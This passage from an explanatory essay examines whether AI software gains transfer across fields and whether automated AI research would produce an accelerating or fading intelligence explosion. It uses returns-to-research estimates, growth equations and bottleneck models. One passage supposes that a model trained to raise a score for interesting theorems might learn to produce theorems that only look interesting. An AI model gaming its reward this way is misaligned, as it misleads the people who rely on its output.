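2. Art is not in the morning, or biology is not in the morning.

The school adds two such clauses for each of the other pairs of exams that have a student in common. If all three pairs do, no timetable satisfies the clauses, and the solver can prove it. When logic solvers get faster, the school gets its timetable sooner, even if nobody has researched timetabling.

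Computer scientists have proved that every problem whose solutions are easy to check can be translated into a SAT instance of manageable size, so in principle better SAT solvers could help with all such problems. But the translated instance can be larger than the original problem, and that growth can wipe out the gain. Suppose a translation turns 20 items into 20², or 400, variables, and a solver needs 2^(0.5m) steps for m variables. It would need 2^200 steps, while trying every combination of the original 20 items takes only 2^20, about a million. Even a much better solver that needed 2^(0.25m) steps would take 2^100.

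Practical solvers often do far better than such worst-case counts because they exploit patterns in the instance. Translation can hide those patterns, as it hid the chessboard's structure from general logic solvers in the rooks example. People who translate a problem can therefore use decades of work on solvers, but may lose the patterns that made the problem easy.

### General methods that replace special tricks

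Some methods work in several fields with little change. AlphaZero's self-play training worked for both chess and Go, whereas decades of work on handwritten scoring rules for chess had barely helped Go programs. After AlphaZero, an improvement in self-play training could help in either game.

A pioneering 1989 network for reading handwritten digits provides a small test of this route. Ho and colleagues describe how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it and updated its training methods, including the optimizer, while keeping the network the same size. The updated version made 60% fewer errors. None of the new methods was specific to handwritten digits, so an old problem benefited from three decades of general progress in training networks.

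General methods rarely replace all earlier ones. Stockfish still relies on alpha–beta search, and the logic solvers that AI agents improved still search through combinations by established methods. In the solvers' case, the gain that carried over was the agents' ability to program.

The same is true of AI systems that search for better programs. Genewein and colleagues mention one that found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to chip circuits. These problems have little in common except that a computer can score each attempt automatically, which matters a great deal for AI.

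### One model for many tasks

Gains can carry over more directly within a language model than between separate programs, such as a chess program and a delivery planner, because a language model uses the same parameters to translate text, write code and answer legal questions. A training method that lowers the loss for the same compute can improve all of these at once. A company that makes the model cheaper to run also makes each of its uses cheaper.

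Even a single model can improve more on some kinds of problems than on others. A better optimizer is likely to help with most kinds of text, whereas better data helps most with text similar to that data.

### What stays local

Gains don't carry over when they depend on a problem's special structure. A solver trick for totals that must be multiples of 0.5 is useless for a model without that property, and most of the AI-written specialist solvers work only on the family of instances they were written for.

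Tuning a program to a benchmark also produces gains that don't carry over to new problems. Suppose developers adjust a solver until it is three times faster on 100 published instances, but it is only 1.2 times faster on 100 new instances of the same kind. Only the 1.2-fold gain carried over, and the remaining factor of 2.5 came from fitting the published instances.

Testing on new instances from the same source reveals this kind of tuning, but it can't show whether a gain carries over to other kinds of problem. The logic solvers that AI agents evolved stayed ahead on new contest instances, but that is little evidence of how well they would work inside a package manager. The benchmark and the intended use can differ much more for AI models, which their developers hope to sell for nearly any office task.

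### Is there one general ability?

If AI progress is broad, models that do well on one test should also do well on others, and a single number should predict most of their scores. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one such number. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. GPT-5 scores about 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 130.

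A related index that Epoch AI built for mathematics shows how such a number works. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a value a that sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an easy question (a = 1, b = 0) and a 27% chance on a hard one (a = 1, b = 2). Raising its ability to 2 increases these chances to 88% and 50%. The formula assumes that whatever makes a model better at one question makes it better at all of them, by amounts that depend only on a and b.

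Epoch AI found some support for a common cause. Progress on the capabilities index, the mathematics index and METR's measure of task length all sped up when reasoning models appeared. On each measure, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, predicted later results well. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones.

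But scores can rise together without any gain carrying over. A company could have one team that works only on chess and another that works only on cooking recipes. If both teams make steady progress, each new model will be better at both than the last, and the two scores will be almost perfectly correlated. A single index would fit them well, even though neither team helped the other. AI companies collect training material for many subjects at once, so some of the common factor behind benchmark scores may come from their spending on all of them.

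The tests also limit what we can learn from the index, because the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover subjects where companies had tried to improve performance.

A fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though it too involves writing code that a computer can score. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, much of the gain in programming didn't carry over to a similar kind of programming. The evidence is limited because the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

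### Forecasting: a gap that closed

Predicting elections, prices or wars is a useful test of breadth. It requires weighing incomplete evidence, and no program can check a forecast when the forecaster makes it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the best AI forecasting bots has done against a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well:

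| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots fell further behind in the first year, then almost caught up in the second. The professionals' lead is much smaller than the variation between questions, so the summer results don't show which team is better. Professionals still did better in the individual rankings. Four of the ten beat every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

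A second comparison suggests the same conclusion. Forecasting Research's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose predictions have been exceptionally accurate.

These results are probably the best evidence that recent gains extend beyond mathematics and code. They don't show what caused the improvement, since the bots' builders could have used better models, better news searches or better ways of combining several forecasts. As in mathematics, every forecasting question eventually gets a definite answer, so developers can test a system on thousands of past questions, provided the model hasn't already been exposed to the outcomes.

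### Why automatic checking helps

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, training can work like this:

1. The model writes, say, 16 solutions.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and finds that four match.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write solutions like those four.
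4. The process repeats with thousands of other problems, and no person has to read any of the solutions.

When the task is to propose a research project, finding out whether a proposal was good may take a year, and a good one can fail through bad luck. The company could ask experts to compare proposals instead. If an expert picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time, it takes about 65 independent experts for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Adding experts doesn't correct a bias they share, so if most of them are impressed by long proposals, the model learns to write long proposals.

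Checking also helps after training. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 10% of its attempts. If a reliable test can pick out a correct program, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of success, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^20, or 12%. Without a test, someone who picks one of the 20 programs at random is right only 10% of the time. A company can therefore turn extra compute into better results much more easily on tasks with checkable results, even if the model is equally skilled at tasks without them.

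### The gap on open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They point out that most tests of whether AI could automate its own development use tasks whose success is easy to verify. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

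This trial is evidence of a large gap, but showing that the gap is growing would take at least two rounds of the same test. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models. The gap could also grow while performance on both kinds of task improved greatly. If success on checkable tasks rose from 30% to 90% and success on open-ended ones rose from 5% to 20%, the gap would widen from 25 to 70 points.

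METR added more open-ended tasks to its measurements in November, when it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their abilities on some other tasks continued to improve exponentially.

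The split between checkable and open-ended work doesn't fully explain where AI agents succeed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports results from inside OpenAI, where the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Those failures came in coding, even though code is usually easier to test than a research plan. Large existing programs, unclear requests and the need for very fast code could all make a task difficult even when a computer can check the result.

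### Benchmark tasks and real tasks

The agents also completed 46% of OpenAI's research tasks that take a person two to four hours. This result can be compared with METR's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes with a given chance of success.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated from capability-index scores that the best models at the start of September could complete benchmark tasks up to 26.7 hours long with 80% reliability. That is 133 times the figure Naam derived from OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the one for Google, which implies that the models could complete real-world tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. The ratios were smaller when Naam compared the same models on both measures, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

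A horizon of 12 minutes and a 46% success rate on tasks of several hours can both be right if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. An agent might fail at one in five short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as missing information, and still finish nearly half of the long ones.

This makes the 80% threshold very sensitive to flawed tasks. If 15% of real requests are impossible as written, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Benchmark designers remove such tasks, so a model can have a much longer horizon on a benchmark than at work even if it is equally capable in both. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead of those in the comparison.

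The ratios also exaggerate the difference in ability if some increases in task length add little difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A 133-fold difference in minutes suggests that benchmark gains overstate what companies can currently hand over to AI, but it doesn't mean that a model is 133 times worse at real work.

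### Does training on checkable tasks improve other work?

The gains of reasoning models carried over to science questions and one test of creative answers, but hardly to creative fiction. Some habits that reinforcement learning encourages, such as checking a step before continuing, could plausibly help with almost any problem, but they can't give a model a sense of which research question is worth a year's work.

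Comparing released models can't show how much of the wider improvement came from training on checkable tasks, because companies change the training text, the human feedback and the amount of reasoning at the same time. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model with the same amount of additional compute, but give only one of them extra mathematics and code with automatic checks. Experts would then grade open-ended work from both, such as research proposals, without knowing which copy produced it. If the copy with the extra mathematics and code did better, the gain would have carried over.

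Gains can also reach new fields if people make more work checkable. Mathematicians once had to check every proof by reading it, but they can now write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean. This is another form of translation, with a similar weakness. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but mathematicians still have to decide whether the theorem is interesting. Automating that judgment would require a score for it, and a model trained to raise the score might learn to produce theorems that only look interesting.

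## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Suppose AI systems could do every task in AI research, and better methods helped with all of them. Progress would still fade if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the AI workforce.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example of progress slowing down even though the AI workforce keeps doubling. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two copies. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months.

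Suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two copies write them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half with each doubling, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last. Progress speeds up whenever a doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the one before it.

### The growth equation

Economists describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth:

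growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the efficiency of the software, such as the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. Its growth rate is proportional, so it is 50% a year whether A rises from 1 to 1.5 or from 100 to 150.
- E is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- λ (lambda) describes how much it helps to add researchers at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.
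- β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that a given team can achieve halves every time A doubles.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

As long as people do the research, E grows only when companies hire more of them. But if AI systems do all of it on a fixed set of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E with A in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^λ × A^(−β), or A^(λ − β), so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. This is the same as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. If λ is 1, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

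Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. When λ is 1, β equals 1/r and the factor becomes 2^(1/r − 1). This is about 0.89 for r = 1.2 and 1.19 for r = 0.8. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the next four look like this:

| Doubling | Days, r = 1.2 | Total days | Days, r = 0.8 | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
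| 2 | 89 | 189 | 119 | 219 |
| 3 | 79 | 268 | 141 | 360 |
| 4 | 71 | 339 | 168 | 529 |
| 5 | 63 | 402 | 200 | 729 |

After five doublings, which make the software 32 times as efficient, the slower run has taken less than twice as long as the faster one. After ten, it has taken about four times as long (2,461 days versus 628). A forecast for the first year or two therefore depends more on how long the first doubling takes than on whether r is above or below 1.

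A fading loop can still be fast. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. By Forethought's rough estimate, this is similar to the yearly progress of AI today, including gains from more and better chips.

With r = 1.2, the durations shrink so quickly that the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 917 days. No real system could do this, because r has to fall, eventually to zero, as software approaches the limits of what a fixed set of chips can do. Nobody knows how far the first systems that could automate AI research would be from those limits.

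### Estimates of r

If effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates for long enough, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if the number of researchers in a field grows by 10% a year and its software becomes 15% more efficient each year, r is 1.5.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used more detailed statistical methods to estimate r for five kinds of software:

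| Domain | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | compute needed for a given strength | tests of proposed changes per day | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | running time | authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | training compute | authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | practice needed | authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
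| Logic solvers | running time | authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The chess range here comes from the study's standard error of 0.15. The central estimate is below 1 for chess and above 1 for the other four, but only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. Epoch AI's companion article, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, says none of the four estimates above 1 is statistically significant, which doesn't fit the published range for logic solvers.

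Software has a much higher r than the economy as a whole. For US productivity, Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.25, and an earlier study by Nicholas Bloom and coauthors estimated 0.32. Although US productivity is well studied, these estimates are weak evidence. Productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in parallel, so the data can't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

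Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency and a daily count of tests. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a misleading r of 2.4, almost three times the result of the full analysis. Fitting the whole equation gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. With these values, each doubling would take only about 6% longer than the last, so a loop that behaved like Stockfish's development would fade very slowly.

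For each of the other four domains, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress. They started from a very broad assumption about r, centered on 1 with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the one data point to narrow it. Their estimate for linear programming, 1.08, is still close to that starting point. Simple division would have given 1.51.

### What counts as progress and effort

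The high estimate for logic solvers depends on Erdil and colleagues' assumption that solvers double in speed every two years, which nobody had measured directly. They based it on the historical two-year doubling of hardware and the time leap experiment's finding that software had mattered at least as much as hardware. Grace, summarizing the contests, reported that solving times fell by 5 to 15% a year. Dividing the rates of improvement by the same growth in the number of authors, about 8% a year, gives an r of 0.6 to 2.0 for Grace's rates and 4.2 for the two-year doubling. Grace's rates are probably low estimates, but they make it much less clear that r is above 1.

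Problem size can also move r across the threshold. For very large problems, Forethought divides the median textbook algorithm family's 28% yearly gain by 7%, a rough growth rate for the number of US programmers and computer science graduates, and gets an r of about 4. The same calculation gives about 2 for problems with a million items and 0.9 for problems with a thousand. These numbers are very rough because most programmers never worked on any of these algorithms, but a different measure of effort wouldn't remove the differences between problem sizes.

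Choosing whose work to count is just as hard. Suppose the efficiency of vision software doubles twice while the number of vision researchers doubles twice, which makes r equal to 1. If ideas from the rest of computer science contributed equally, and the combined group of researchers doubled only once, r is 2. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field is new, narrow measures of research input often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a small base.

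Ho and Whitfill (2025) ran into this problem with language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. When they measured effort by the number of papers, their central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models fell between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, and its 90% range, 1.07 to 3.21, was the only one that excluded 1.

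They also measured effort inside OpenAI, where compute grew about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025 and staff grew about 2.3-fold. With compute weighted at two-thirds and staff at one-third, roughly their shares of research spending, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training became about three times as efficient each year, so r is about 0.96. This method leaves out ideas from university researchers, whose numbers and compute probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise r.

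The estimates for AI fields also don't measure the compute needed to run a system, which the self-improvement loop depends on most directly. The vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a program needs. The chess data do measure the compute needed to run a program, but chess programs don't do research.

### Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion

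Forethought estimates that r for AI software is currently about 1 to 4. It starts from values such as 1.4 for computer vision, then adjusts for progress those values leave out. If training methods and post-training improvements each double efficiency over the same period, software has doubled twice, so counting only training methods would halve the estimate of r. Counting new abilities might raise r by up to another factor of two. Forethought then lowers its estimate to about 0.5 to 2 for self-improvement on fixed hardware, because the past progress happened while compute was growing rapidly.

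Forethought's forecast begins when AI can do all of AI research and development. By then, it expects an AI workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers, which might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. After that, r determines whether progress speeds up or fades. If r were 3 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Forethought considers an explosion "at least decently likely" but warns against confidence in either outcome.

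Chan and colleagues forecast a slower acceleration. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three AI fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They start from the current pace, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and AI progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, assuming no other bottlenecks.

The 17 months depend on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Growth models usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. With the same r but a λ of 1, the 17 months become 23. With the λ of 0.39 from the chess data, reaching a tenfold pace would take more than four and a half years. So an r above 1 doesn't by itself mean progress would accelerate quickly.

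Other models change the assumption that AI suddenly supplies all the effort. In Davidson and Houlden (2025), people and AI systems do research together, and AI's share grows as software becomes more efficient. In July 2026, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek modeled automated research on both software and hardware. Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, automating both fast enough could in principle produce explosive growth even if some tasks were hard to automate.

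Also in July 2026, Cunningham and coauthors looked for the point at which AI could keep accelerating its own progress even if human labor and training compute stopped growing. Chan and colleagues cite this work and write that the productivity gains from AI have not reached that point but are probably getting close.

Philip Trammell's model limits how much research can happen at once. In Jones's equation, a company with enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In Trammell's model, the effect of additional researchers depends on how good the software already is, so suddenly adding many of them can't produce an equally sudden advance. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also concludes that limits on parallel work could delay runaway growth even after AI research is automated.

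Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions whether growth would head toward infinity. The usual equation treats improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in steps that each take time. If a system starts with an ability of 2 and adds the square of its current ability at each step, its ability becomes 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is much faster than exponential but always finite. In the continuous version of this rule, ability becomes infinite after half a step.

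Growth that happens in steps can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of the steps shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord considers this very unlikely and expects that an explosion, if one happened, would be faster than exponential until the steps could not get any shorter. Ord also points out that most of these models describe a growing number of equally able researchers. They leave out I. J. Good's original idea that the systems become more intelligent, which might make growth faster.

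### Which fields are a fair comparison?

Every forecast so far takes its value of r from fields other than automated AI research. Christiano, who proposed the chess comparisons, argued that several such fields together can inform a guess about a new one, even if none of them closely resembles future AI. If software improved at similar rates in many unrelated fields, a completely different rate in the next one would be somewhat surprising.

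Some of Christiano's readers objected that chess is in the sample because its progress is easy to measure, and that this may make it unusual. They added that nearly all progress came from software in some fields and from hardware in others. With such a wide range, the average is little help in predicting where a new field will fall.

The economic studies have the same selection problem. Bloom and coauthors wanted to include the falling price of light, but they couldn't decide whose research to count, since generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. Erdil and colleagues recount that Bloom's group reported only the cases where it could match research to results. Fields where ideas come from many places are therefore likely to be missing from such studies, and AI research may be one such field.

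The share of progress that came from software also doesn't show what r is. If nobody worked on a program for ten years, all of its speedup came from hardware, but that doesn't show how much the program would have improved if people had tried. The same problem applies to the half of textbook algorithm families that barely improved. Some have a proven limit, so their r is close to zero, while others may have been neglected.

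Researchers also disagree about which field deserves the most weight. Epoch AI prefers chess because it has the best data, and treats the chess estimate of 0.83 as weak evidence against an explosion. Forethought gives more weight to image recognition because it is closer to advanced AI. Both groups use the same table of results, so this difference in weighting largely explains why Forethought is more optimistic about high returns. Better data makes the chess estimate more precise, but can't show that AI research resembles chess programming. Estimates of r also differ between software and hardware. Davidson has estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics processors, though both may be too high.

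Christiano's argument seems like a good reason not to treat AI as a complete unknown. The evidence from these fields is consistent with both acceleration and fading, but it makes an r of 0.01 or 100 look unlikely. The objections are strongest against basing the forecast on a single field or a single average.

### A few general insights or many local ones?

How far one field can inform another also depends on the kind of discovery that drives progress. In a 2008 debate on their shared blog, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson took opposite positions on this.

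Yudkowsky argued that a few deep insights can improve thinking in general. Human brains have much the same basic design as chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do physics, build cities and write software. A relatively small change in design had effects across nearly every field. An AI that found similar improvements in its own design might therefore gain many abilities at once, and it might progress much faster than earlier programs did.

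Hanson argued that ability comes mostly from a large stock of specific knowledge and tools, which many people and organizations build up piece by piece. He thought that general insights are rare and that most matter less than they seem to at first. On this view, an AI company would have to improve thousands of separate methods and would keep depending on what others had learned. Progress would be broader and more gradual, without one system suddenly getting far ahead of the others.

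The record of algorithmic progress supports both views. The transformer, a single new design, accounted for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for language models, and it helped with translation, programming and conversation. Solvers, by contrast, owe much of their speed to many separate additions. The benefit that small language models get from better training text also fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

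The disagreement affects what r means. If general insights drive progress, using one value of r for all AI software is a reasonable simplification, though progress may come in jumps that a smooth curve doesn't predict. Stockfish's neural network caused such a jump, so Erdil and colleagues had to use a model that allowed for jumps. If progress consists of many local improvements, each kind of software has its own r, and a single value hides which kinds have stopped improving.

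### One average or a spread of values

The average of the five central estimates in the table is 1.69. A forecaster who used it would conclude that self-improvement accelerates. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 days, as in the earlier example, ten doublings would take about a year. Using the value for each field separately gives very different results:

| Source of r | r | Days for ten doublings |
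|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 2,120 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 810 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 460 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 410 |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 250 |
| Average of the five | 1.69 | 380 |

If each field were equally likely to resemble AI research, the average time would be 810 days, more than twice the time calculated from the average r. Very high values of r save little time because the first few doublings still take a while, but values below 1 can add years. Averaging r before making the forecast therefore underestimates the average time, because it lets the high r for logic solvers offset the low r for chess.

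The probability of acceleration also changes. Acceleration would be certain if r were exactly 1.69, but only four of the five central estimates are above 1, which suggests 80%. Each estimate is also uncertain. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives a chance that r is above 1 of roughly 12% for chess, 55% for linear programming, 78% for reinforcement learning, 86% for vision and at least 95% for logic solvers. Weighting the five equally gives an overall chance of about two in three. Using only chess would give 12%, and using only the two AI fields would give about 82%.

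These probabilities are based on the published estimates, taken at face value, and don't account for limits on compute. Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding compute fixed could cut r by two-thirds, which would leave only one of the five central estimates, the one for logic solvers, above 1. The size of this cut depends on how well additional research labor can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using the records of four AI companies.

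So far, the spread has represented uncertainty about a single r. But if Hanson is right, different parts of an AI system could have different values of r at the same time. Suppose an AI researcher spends half of its compute on writing code and half on interpreting experiments. Better methods make coding 1,024 times as efficient (ten doublings) but interpretation only twice as efficient (one doubling). The researcher now needs a quarter of its original total compute for interpretation and almost none for coding, so the same chips can run about four times as many researchers. Averaging the two improvements gives 5.5 doublings, which would wrongly suggest a 45-fold gain.

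## Slow steps and fixed computing power as limits

The work that improves least also limits the overall gain in a whole laboratory. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. A project of ten consecutive ten-day tasks takes 100 days. If AI makes nine of the tasks 1,000 times faster, those nine take 0.09 days but the tenth still takes ten, so the project takes 10.09 days and is 9.9 times faster. Even if the nine tasks took no time, the project would be only 10 times faster.

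In a real laboratory, each kind of task would speed up by a different amount. The figures in this example are invented:

| Task | Days before | Speedup | Days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of ideas | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Writing code | 35 | 20 | 1.75 |
| Running experiments | 30 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Judging results | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Choosing directions | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Whole project | 100 | 2.6 | 38.75 |

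The average speedup, weighted by the days each task used to take, is 8.5, but the project is only 2.6 times faster. Experiments used to take less than a third of the project's time and now take more than half. Making coding instantaneous would raise the overall speedup only to 2.7, while doubling the speed of experiments would raise it to 3.5.

Some slow steps are waiting times that extra workers can't shorten. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. If each new model takes three months of research and three months of training, instant research would only halve the time between models. A company could avoid some of the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, but it is unclear how much a model can improve this way.

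The software that AI improves can also have parts that improve slowly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. If each process uses half of the compute, perfecting one of them can at most halve the total compute used. Some parts also have a limit on how far they can improve. For example, a routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI starts to improve the remaining part. They expect AI to help more with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model cheaper to run, than with redesigning the network itself.

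### When tasks can replace each other

The calculation with ten tasks assumes that every project needs the same amount of each task. In practice, researchers can often do more of one task and less of another. If writing code takes almost no effort, a team can build and test ten rough ideas instead of spending weeks deciding which one is best.

Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. For ten equally important tasks it is

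R = (0.1 × x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + 0.1 × x₁₀^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where R is research output and x₁ to x₁₀ are the amounts of each task that the team completes, all relative to their level before AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how easily tasks can replace each other. If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, a team that minimizes its costs will use about σ% less of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, tasks can't replace each other at all. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a single slow task eventually limits the whole. When it is 1 or more, there is no such ceiling.

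For a given σ below 1, the ceiling is the value R approaches as nine of the ten tasks become unlimited. The terms for those tasks shrink to zero because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. The team can now put everyone on the tenth task and do ten times as much of it, so x₁₀ is 10 and the formula reduces to R = 10^(1/(1−σ)). The ceiling is about 18 with strong complementarity, such as σ = 0.2, and 100,000 with weak complementarity, such as σ = 0.8.

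| σ | Output if nine tasks become 1,000 times faster | Output if they become unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 271 | 100,000 |

At σ = 0.8, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters, though the slow task still reduces a 1,000-fold speedup to 271-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that economic models of AI-driven growth usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67. Those values would put the ceiling between 100 and about 1,000. But they come from studies of how machines and workers replace each other in whole economies, and AI research may be different.

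### Researchers and chips

The same function can describe research labor and the compute used for experiments:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is labor and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. A laboratory can move people from a fast task to a slow one, but it can't turn them into chips, so the ceiling is much lower when compute is the limit. If γ is two-thirds and compute is fixed, unlimited labor would multiply research effort by only 1.1 for σ = 0.2, 1.5 for σ = 0.5 and 5 for σ = 0.8.

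Whitfill and Wu apply this to a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, AI labor can replace experiments, and progress accelerates whenever r, the returns to research, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the weight of compute reduces r. A weight of two-thirds cuts r by two-thirds, so progress accelerates only if r is above 3. If σ is below 1, no number of AI researchers can sustain the acceleration. Progress could then keep accelerating only if improvements became easier to find over time. In that case a fixed team of human researchers would have been enough, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

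To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58 with this method.

But a test on a small model may not show what works in a large one, and frontier models were growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with K as the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. This time σ was −0.10. Although σ can't be negative in the production function, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labor can't replace such experiments at all.

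Both results can come from the same facts. In a simplified history, the price of compute falls to a tenth while salaries stay the same, and a company responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. The relative price of compute changes tenfold and the quantity changes a hundredfold, so σ is 2. But the company's largest training runs also grow 100-fold, so an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before, and the company runs as many per employee as it used to. For these experiments, the relative price changes tenfold and the quantity doesn't change, so σ is 0.

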